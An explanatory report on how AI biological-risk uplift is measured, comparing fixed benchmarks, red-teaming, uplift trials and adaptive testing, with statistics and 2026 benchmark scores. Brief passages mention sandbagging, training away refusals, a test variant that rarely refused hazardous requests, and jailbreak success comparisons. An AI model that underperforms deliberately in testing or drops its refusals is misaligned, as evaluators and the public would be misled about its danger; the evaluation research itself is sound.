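# Fixed Question Sets and Adaptive Questioning as Measures of Biological Uplift from AI

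## What uplift is and how it is tested

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, suggest why an experiment failed and help plan the next one. The same help could serve someone who wants to cause a disease outbreak, so developers and governments want to know how much biological uplift a model gives. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, and biological uplift is uplift that concerns biological harm. Even alarming answers give no uplift if they only repeat what a search engine would have found.

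Some testers use a fixed question set, or benchmark, which is a list of questions and a scoring key that they choose before testing and use unchanged for every model. Others use adaptive questioning, in which a person or a program questions the model over several rounds and bases each question on the earlier answers. Both methods lead to a judgment about how dangerous a model is, but neither measures uplift unless someone also measures what people achieve without the model.

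### Uplift as a ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio as the main measure:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

Suppose that 10 out of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 40 out of 100 similar people succeed with an AI system as well. Then the ratio U is 40% / 10% = 4. The 10% is the baseline, the success rate of the comparison group, which has no AI system. A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference. The ratios Vaccaro and colleagues collected from published tests range from 0.94, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect, to 2.5. Two groups are necessary because anyone who did the task both ways would bring experience from the first attempt to the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average.

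The ratio misleads when the baseline is close to zero. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold, and so is a rise from 20% to 100%. Among 1,000 people, the first rise adds 4 successes and the second adds 800. Four may be far too many if each success could kill thousands, but a reader who sees only "U = 5" cannot tell which rise it describes. Evaluators therefore have to report both success rates with the ratio.

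When the measure is the share of people who succeed, U also has a ceiling. If 20% of people succeed unaided, U cannot exceed 5, and if half do, it cannot exceed 2. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers plan their samples around the smallest effect that would worry them, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. No model could reach that figure on a task that more than a fifth of people manage alone.

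When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the denominator is zero and U goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny, since the AI system has apparently made an incapable person capable. The flag is reasonable if people could not have done the task unaided, but a zero in a small group is weak evidence of that. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a group of ten would still have no successes about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and one success in the AI group would then raise the flag.

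Testers must also decide which "other available tools" to give the comparison group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift experiments, and found that these tools varied widely. Some comparison groups had basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. One interviewee worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point gradually rises as AI spreads into everyday tools. If success rates rose by 50% three times in a row, and testers compared each model only with its predecessor, each comparison would show U = 1.5, although the total increase would be about 3.4-fold.

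### What "performance" can mean

We can use a harmless example from applied biology, a batch of home-brewed beer that has stopped fermenting too early, to distinguish four quantities that people often confuse.

A multiple-choice question can test the model's knowledge, in this case whether it can name the usual causes of a stalled fermentation. The best answer anyone can get from the model may be much better than that. A professional brewer who supplies the temperature and sugar readings, rejects a vague reply and asks again might get a full diagnosis. But the answer depends on the user, and a beginner who types that the bucket has stopped bubbling will probably get a general list of possibilities. Whether the beginner can then fix the problem can be judged only from the beer, because they must also take the right reading, pick the right suggestion and carry it out without contaminating the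 batch.

A routine test of knowledge may not show the best answer a model can give. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to perform at its best. It has no natural end point, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. How close an ordinary user gets to the best answer depends on their skill with AI tools. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Acting on an answer also takes manual skill, materials and time.

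The quantities do not always shrink in that order, because users bring their own knowledge. A brewer who lacks one fact may succeed with a model that could not have solved the whole problem. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. They add a synergy ratio, S, which is the result of people with AI divided by the higher of the other two results. Suppose that in the earlier example the system alone completes the task 60 times out of 100. U is still 4, but S = 40 / 60, or about 0.67. People gained a great deal from the system but did worse with it than the system did alone. As they learned to use it, their 40% could rise towards 60% without any change in the model.

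So a low figure for current users does not show what future users could do with the same model. One expert who spoke to Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often fail to separate these two questions.

### Three kinds of test

A fixed question set on brewing might contain 300 questions about faults in fermentation, each with one correct answer. Every model answers the same questions, and a program calculates the percentage it got right. Another team can easily repeat the test on the next model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists reproducibility and breadth among the strengths of automated tests, but says their main limit is that they poorly reflect the back-and-forth of real misuse.

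Expert red-teaming is adaptive questioning by specialists who look for the most dangerous help a model can give. For a harmless example, a master brewer might spend a day trying to get a model to solve a problem her colleagues could not solve, following up on promising answers. A single success would be an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely establish what a motivated person could have achieved with ordinary web search.

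An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have the AI system with people who have only other tools, usually the internet. A researcher might recruit 200 people who have never brewed, give half of them a model as well as the internet, and count the drinkable batches in each group. This design supplies both numbers in the ratio. It is slow and expensive, and it covers only the route the researcher chose. An expert pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that if a trial finds no uplift on one route to a harmful result, the other routes remain open.

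Nobody can ethically run such a trial on a real weapon, so researchers use a proxy, a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. How well the proxy represents the dangerous task has to be tested. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks (R² > 0.25) before anyone extends the findings. This threshold is modest, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

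### Fixing the questions and fixing the rule

A tester can use a fixed set of questions or let the questions vary. Whichever they choose, they can decide on the outcome measure and the decision rule either in advance or after seeing the results. These two choices are easy to confuse because the word "fixed" is used for both.

Pre-registration means recording the outcomes, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees the data. A decision rule might be that the developer will add safeguards if the AI group's success rate is at least twice the baseline. Without such a rule, readers can disagree about whether a score of 70% is alarming or reassuring. A researcher who chooses the outcome after seeing the data can also report a false alarm and leave out the other results. A trial that measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of producing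 at least one. A developer with a product to release might be more tempted to report only the outcomes that showed no effect.

| | Outcome and decision rule left open | Outcome and decision rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | Most benchmarks: every model gets the same questions, but no rule links a score to a decision | A benchmark with a pass mark that the tester sets before the test |
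| **Free questions** | Most expert red-teaming: specialists follow up as they see fit and judge the result afterwards | A pre-registered uplift trial: participants ask the model anything, but the task, the scoring and the comparison are settled |

A scoring key determines which answers are correct, but not what total score should cause concern. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this for automated tests by setting "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance that the company chooses in advance. These thresholds do not automatically determine the company's decision, because an internal advisory group considers them alongside other evidence, including expert red-teaming, before it makes a recommendation.

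Vaccaro and colleagues consider pre-registration essential for uplift studies because the results can affect decisions about releasing a model. They propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry, where independent reviewers could check a study's plan before data collection without exposing sensitive methods to the public.

Zhang would also have testers specify the attacker's skills, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time in advance. Testers who choose these after seeing the results can get almost any answer. For example, if a model produces a correct solution in 2% of independent attempts, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Which figure is relevant depends on how long the imagined attacker can keep trying and whether they would recognise the correct solution among the failures.

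### Ability and refusal

A model may leave a question unanswered because it is unable to answer or because it refuses. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many also add classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous exchanges. If a test is run with these safeguards on, the score reflects both the model's ability and its refusals.

In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI changed the limits on what it will answer and who may use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for both models on a test of biological risk knowledge. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6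 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Because the weights are identical, the 15-point gap probably reflects a difference in willingness to answer rather than in knowledge.

OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the indicative threshold of 80%, while its unadjusted score was below the threshold. The adjusted score is probably too high, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. In a safety decision, though, overestimating a model's ability is more tolerable than underestimating it.

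A cleaner way to measure a model's ability is to test a version that hardly ever refuses, which OpenAI's framework provides for. Attackers find ways around refusals, and anyone with the model's weights, whether published or stolen, can train the refusals away. The developer also runs the test to find out how strong the safeguards need to be, which it could not learn from a test with the safeguards already in place. Even with safeguards off, a low score does not prove low ability, because a model might deliberately underperform in testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

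Refusals should be measured separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested one version of a later OpenAI model under several settings, from no biological safeguards to the full set that the public gets. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant, with the classifiers off, that rarely refused a set of requests that earlier models had tended to refuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the public product would have missed the weakness.

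Uplift trials face the same problem. If participants use an ordinary public product, the trial measures uplift with safeguards on, and those safeguards can change partway through. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more often while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment.

### The thresholds

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Each developer defines its own thresholds, but the main ones for biology concern helping novices with known weapons and helping skilled groups with novel ones.

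OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A trial whose participants have never studied biology tests a less trained group than either company describes.

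For novel weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to suitable tools. In the second case, there is no user to uplift. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Such teams are harder to recruit for an experiment than novices, and their baseline for a novel weapon may be so close to zero that the ratio would be nearly useless, so testers rely more on expert judgement.

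The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI measures its High threshold against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A trial whose comparison group uses today's internet, where ordinary search includes AI, may therefore find less uplift from a model than it would with either baseline.

The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold on May 26, 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. But Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that the company was still applying the April 2025 version in late October. Zhang compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that some specified the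 attacker's education, budget or time, some used labels such as "low skilled" without explaining them, and several described no attacker.

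## What each method estimates in theory

A fixed question set estimates an average, the share of questions of a certain kind that a model answers correctly. Adaptive questioning estimates the most alarming result that a questioner can find within a budget of attempts, hours or money. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose experts mark each answer from 0 to 100 for how much it would help a brewer. Model A averages 40 and Model B averages 45, but A's answers vary more (a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 8 for B). If the marks follow a bell curve, the best of 100 answers will typically score about 78 for A and only 65 for B.

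The best result also depends on how many answers testers collect. For model A, it would typically be about 63 after 10 answers, 78 after 100 and 89 after 1,000, while the average stays at 40. Readers therefore cannot judge the model from a best result of 78 unless they also know how many answers testers collected.

### The precision of an average

If a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 60%. The standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 7 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

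*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways of analysing benchmark scores for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the paper, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The 7-point margin is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. If a model gave identical answers every time, it would score exactly 60% on those 200 questions, with no uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular set even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

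Generalizing also requires the 200 questions to resemble a random sample of the larger population. For biological harm, nobody has a complete list of what an attacker would need to know, so the question writers have to rely on judgement. The interval does not include the error this introduces.

### At least one success

Many red-teaming exercises record only whether a questioner obtained a worrying result. If each attempt has the same chance p of producing one, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one worrying result in K attempts is

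1 − (1 − p)^K

In an invented example, an attempt yields a worrying result 2% of the time with an AI system and 1% of the time without it.

| Attempts | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | about 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | about 1.1 |

The AI system doubles the chance of success on each attempt in every row. The ratio falls because, with enough attempts, almost everyone succeeds. A trial with one attempt per person would give U = 2.0 and a trial with 200 attempts would give 1.1, and both would be correct. A more stable measure is the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success, which is 35 with the AI system and 69 without it.

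Unequal budgets distort the results more. Suppose that the AI system makes no difference, so that both groups succeed on 1% of attempts. If each member of the AI group makes 200 attempts and each member of the comparison group makes 50, then 87% of the AI group and 39% of the comparison group will succeed at least once, and U will be about 2.2. Unequal budgets can also make a helpful system look harmful, since 50 attempts with the helpful system produce a lower success rate (64%) than 200 attempts without it (87%).

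Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two methods of getting a model to comply with forbidden requests. One method had succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. But the first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. They point out that a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. They liken the comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Collecting more responses can also reverse a ranking of models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that the model that had looked safer of the two looked less safe after they collected 1,000 responses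 to each question.

### When attempts are not independent

The figures in the table depend on independence, which often fails. A model that always answers 20% of a set of questions and never answers the rest averages 20%, and after 49 tries at each question it will still have answered only 20% of them. A model with a 20% chance on every question also averages 20%, but after 49 tries it will almost certainly have answered them all. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this difference in an experiment. Under most settings of one model, about 20% of single attempts succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings gave many more requests a small chance of success.

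When the chance differs from one question to the next, the formula becomes one minus the product of the separate chances of failure. A few questions with unusually high chances then account for much of the risk, and a small test may not include any of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest chance of a harmful answer to any question in a large collection from a small sample of it. They found that this highest chance rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew. Using 900 questions to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. This is useful for estimating what millions of ordinary users might come across by accident. But the forecasts require later questions to be of the same kind as the test questions, and Jones and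 colleagues limited them to people who do not adapt.

An expert questioner adapts by learning what to ask. Suppose that in the invented example the chance of success with the AI system starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt. By the 50th attempt it is 6.9%, and the chance of at least one success so far is about 90%, compared with 64% if it had stayed at 2%. If the comparison group still has a 1% chance per attempt, the ratio rises from 2 at the first attempt to about 2.3 after 50. However, people who search the internet also learn from what they read, and if they learned faster than the AI group, the ratio would fall more steeply than in the table. Correcting for this afterwards requires knowing how quickly each group learned.

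Both groups therefore need the same budget, and the testers have to state it and choose whether to measure it in hours or attempts. Hours are usually the better unit, since a real attacker has limited time and no reason to count attempts. If a question to a model takes one minute and a web search takes ten, equal hours give the AI group ten times as many attempts. Equalising attempts would leave out the time that the model saves, which is part of its uplift.

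### From questions to a whole task

Uplift concerns whole tasks, and a score on questions does not directly show how often someone would complete one. Suppose a drinkable batch of beer depends on five steps, and a beginner with a model's help gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the beginner gets all five right 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Without independence, the same step scores are compatible with overall success rates from 0% to 80%. If the same fifth of beginners fails every step and everyone else gets every step right, 80% make a drinkable batch. If a different fifth fails at each step, nobody does. Feedback between steps can also raise the success rate. A brewer who notices each mistake at once and has one chance to correct it gets each step right 96% of the time and the whole batch right 82% of the time. This works only for mistakes that show early, because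 a brewer who discovers an infection by tasting the finished beer has to start again.

An average over steps also hides which step matters most. Without AI, a beginner might complete four of the steps 80% of the time but the fifth only 10% of the time, so the whole batch would succeed about 4% of the time. A model that raises only the fifth step to 80% would raise the batch's success rate to 33%, an eightfold uplift, but the average over the five steps would rise only from 66% to 80%. Another model might raise the four easy steps to 95% and leave the fifth at 10%. Its average would be nearly as high, at 78%, but the batch would still succeed only about 8% of the time.

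Paskov and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe benchmarks alone as poor predictors of real-world effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a regression, fitted to past uplift trials, that predicts uplift from scores on familiar benchmarks. Developers could then forecast the uplift of a minor new version from its scores and keep human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. The method would need many comparable trials, which hardly exist yet. It might also fail when it was needed most, because an AI model that solved the hardest step for the first time would differ from all the models in the data.

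### Stopping, scoring and leaving things out

A questioner who can stop at any time will be tempted to stop when a result looks alarming. This distorts an estimate of how often such results occur, though it doesn't affect an existence proof, since the result exists however the search ended. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and many red-teamers each stop at the first worrying answer and report one success divided by the number of attempts. Someone who succeeds on the fifth attempt reports 20%, and someone who needs 100 attempts reports 1%. The average of these reports would be about 8%, four times the true rate. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives about 2%, but only if the red-teamers recorded their failures. Stopping early can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because another hour of questions might have produced something worse.

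Choosing the scoring after seeing the answers causes a different problem, because anyone who does so can choose the conclusion. Suppose that ten brewers with a model and ten without it each write a plan, and judges mark the plans out of 10. With a pass mark of 5, eight plans pass in each group, so U = 1. With a pass mark of 7, four plans pass in the AI group and two in the other, so U = 2. With a pass mark of 9, one plan passes in the AI group and none in the other, so U is infinite. Each of these pass marks is defensible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of freedom in scoring among the threats to a trial's statistical conclusions.

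The judges also make mistakes, and a search for the best result is more likely to pick one up as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a questioner who makes 50 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model never says anything dangerous. After 200 attempts the chance is 87%. Averages are less sensitive to such errors but are still affected by them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time. A judge who correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each system reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge tends to miss harmful answers from the first and flag harmless answers from the second. They recommend checking the judge separately for every system in a comparison.

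Fixing everything in advance prevents these errors but allows the opposite error of omitting the important question. Psychologists call this construct underrepresentation, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes it as measuring only the part of performance that the model makes easier. In the brewing example, a set might cover the four easy steps and leave out the fifth. Adding more questions about the easy steps would narrow the interval around the score without making the set more relevant. Even if one question in a set of 200 covered the fifth step, it would count for only half a percentage point of the score. An expert free to follow up might notice within an hour that success depends on that step.

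### Computerised adaptive testing

One form of adaptive questioning keeps a prepared list of questions and lets a rule choose among them. In computerised adaptive testing, which medical and nursing boards use for licensing exams, a program gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well and easier ones to those who are not. The usual basis is item response theory, a statistical model of how people answer test questions. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

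P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher and a is 1, the chance is 73%.

The test begins with a rough estimate of the candidate's ability. After each answer, the program updates the estimate and picks the unused question expected to improve it most. It ranks questions by their information, a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.05 at a 95% chance, so it would take about five questions of the second kind to improve the estimate as much as one of the first. The test ends after a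 set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

Candidates answer different questions, but their scores are comparable because the calculation accounts for difficulty. Someone who gets half of a hard selection right receives a higher θ than someone who gets half of an easy one right. This requires good estimates of difficulty, and a question writer's opinion may not be enough. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

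Several groups have applied the method to language models:

- Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated difficulties from the results of 102 models and then tested other models during their training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they got steadier and more valid results than random selection gave with fifty times as many questions.
- Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results from more than 3,000 models and added a third parameter for correct answers that do not reflect ability, such as lucky guesses. On a set of 5,600 common-sense questions, 41 were enough to come close to the ability estimate from the whole set.
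- Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models with a secret bank of 2,815 medical questions, whose difficulties came from the answers of over 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test used 1.3% of the bank, about 37 questions, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

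The gain was smaller on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biological knowledge that could contribute to weapons. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used some of its 29 models to estimate the questions' difficulties, then tried to rank ten others. With 78 adaptively chosen questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the full set. With 78 randomly chosen questions and ordinary percentage scores, the correlation was 0.86. Most of the saving evidently comes from overlap among the questions, and the choice of questions adds only a little. The paper also warns that the difficulties apply only to the group of models used to estimate them, and that safety may not be a single trait that one number can describe.

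Computerised adaptive testing estimates general ability from a bank of questions, much as a fixed set does, but with fewer questions. Expert red-teaming instead looks for dangers that nobody has written a question about. If a model's answer about a stalled fermentation mentions an unfamiliar remedy, a master brewer will ask about the remedy, while the adaptive program will move on to the next question of suitable difficulty. Zheng and colleagues present their test as a tool for screening and monitoring, and say it cannot replace safety studies.

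Preparing the question bank can even remove the questions that would give the most useful warnings. Li and colleagues discarded questions on which the models' results hardly varied, since such questions do not help rank the models. This removes questions that every model gets wrong, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the first correct answer to one of them could be the most important result.

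## Evidence from fixed question sets

Developers rely heavily on fixed question sets to test their models for biological risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an Epoch AI review of eight developers' published tests, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. A fourth, BioLP-bench, appears in xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

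### How the main sets work

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe WMDP-Bio, the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They set out the stages through which someone might misuse biology, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. The questions cover early steps and topics close to the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of that knowledge would help attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The paper lists 1,520 biology questions, but developers use a version with 1,273. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

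The team also held back 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This suggests that the public set is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge, although two models are a small sample.

LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research. Its 2,457 multiple-choice questions cover eight kinds of research task, such as interpreting figures and retrieving information from databases. FutureHouse designed the set to test whether AI could help scientists, not to measure danger. Safety testers often use one part of it, ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. In each, the test-taker reads a published laboratory procedure with an error added and chooses the change that would correct it.

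In BioLP-bench, the model also has to find an error in a procedure, but it describes the error in its own words and another model grades the answer. The 800 questions come from only 11 procedures, so they provide less independent information than 800 questions from separate procedures would.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, tests knowledge of how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. The original version has 322 questions, many of them with images. The questions are meant to cover knowledge that specialists pick up at work and that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets a mark only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Tossing a coin for each statement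 would give a 1 in 16 chance of getting a four-statement question right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance for a ten-statement question.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They argue that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz and that the artificial errors in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA may be unlike the ones people make. An attacker could also look up the correct version of a published procedure.

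### Scores in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including the company's own model, Beam. The company used the second version of the VCT, released in July 2026, and three newer question sets.

| Set | Questions used | Highest score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | 107 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
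| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 47.9% | 14% |

The human reference for the VCT is the experts' score on the same questions, while for the other sets it is a score that SecureBio reports as higher than the typical expert's. All 13 models scored above the reference on the human pathogen test, and the lowest model score was 48.3%.

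The VCT's strict marking makes the gap between experts and models look wider than it may be. Suppose every question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 21% of the questions right (0.77⁶). Someone with 91% accuracy will get about 57% right. A gap of 14 points on single statements becomes about 36 points on whole questions. Strict marking is still defensible, since one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

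These scores are weak evidence for ranking the open-weight models by knowledge. The top five models on the human pathogen test scored within one point of each other, and with 100 questions the standard error of a score near 60% is about 5 points. Reflection AI ran each model three times, which reduces random variation in the answers but does not add questions.

The table also omits closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may score higher. The figures don't show how fast models have improved on the VCT. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites 43.8% for an earlier frontier model, but that score is for the original version. The second version has a different set of questions, and Reflection AI left out the 172 that require images.

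### One family of models across four sets

When the questions stay the same, a developer can compare each new model with its predecessors. Amazon has published results for three Nova models. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared Nova Premier with Nova 1.0 Pro in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) added Nova 2.0 Lite in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

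| Set | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| VCT | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The three models scored almost the same on WMDP-Bio, but Nova Premier scored about twice as high as Nova 1.0 Pro on BioLP-bench and the VCT. A developer that tracked only WMDP-Bio would have missed this large improvement in practical troubleshooting. The small differences are much less informative. Nova 2.0 Lite's one-point lead over Nova Premier on ProtocolQA is a single question out of 108, and Amazon reported the best of three reasoning settings for Nova 2.0 Lite, which slightly favours it.

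Developing all of WMDP, which covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, cost more than $200,000, or about $50 for each of its 4,157 questions. Once the questions exist, testing another model takes only computing time.

Both newer Nova models scored above the virologists' 22.1% on the VCT, yet Amazon judged both to be below its threshold for biological weapons. A model meets that threshold if its interactive help, beyond what public tools offer, would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. None of the four question sets tests this, so Amazon also commissioned tests that relied on human judgement.

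### What a low score can rule out

Fixed question sets are most useful for safety decisions when models do badly on them. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg similarly call low scores a good sign and high scores "highly ambiguous".

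A low score from a model without search doesn't show that the same model would be unhelpful with search. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from which they had removed material about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models knew little about the topics in WMDP-Bio, but they could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

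Few current models get low scores. Ho and Berg found that most public biology sets had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the sets could hardly distinguish between them. Models had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly exceeded them by mid-2025. The VCT was the main exception. In a December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

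The top VCT score in Reflection AI's tests was 56.4%, so the test can still distinguish good models from better ones. But it can no longer rule out danger from models that score more than twice as high as the experts. Even so, Ho and Berg remained sceptical about inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, and thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

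Once every model outscores the experts, a developer may compare its model with other models instead. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the human pathogen test, about 30 points above the human reference. Reflection AI still rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", largely because comparable open-weight models already existed. This is a sensible way to estimate what one more release adds, but the "boiling frog" problem returns if every developer reasons this way.

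### Why a score may be too high

Multiple-choice questions reward models that can spot the right answer without knowing it. Question writers often make the correct option longer or more carefully worded than the others, for example, and a model can learn to prefer such options. If k is the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, and g is its success rate when it guesses, then

score = k + (1 − k)g

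With four options and blind guessing, the chance of a correct guess, g, is 25%, and a score of 82% implies that the model knows 76% of the answers. If clues in the wording raise g to 45%, the same score implies that it knows only 67%.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this problem by selecting a subset of WMDP-Bio that resists such shortcuts and by preparing a version in which the model receives only the question, without the answer options. In this format, usually called cloze, the program calculates to which candidate answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The model can no longer compare the options, although the wording of each answer still affects its probability.

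Results from *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, suggest that format matters a great deal. The new set replaced multiple choice with open answers and made the tasks more realistic, for instance by requiring models to find information in files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original set, depending on the model. Because the format and the tasks changed together, the drop does not show how much of the earlier scores came from guessing.

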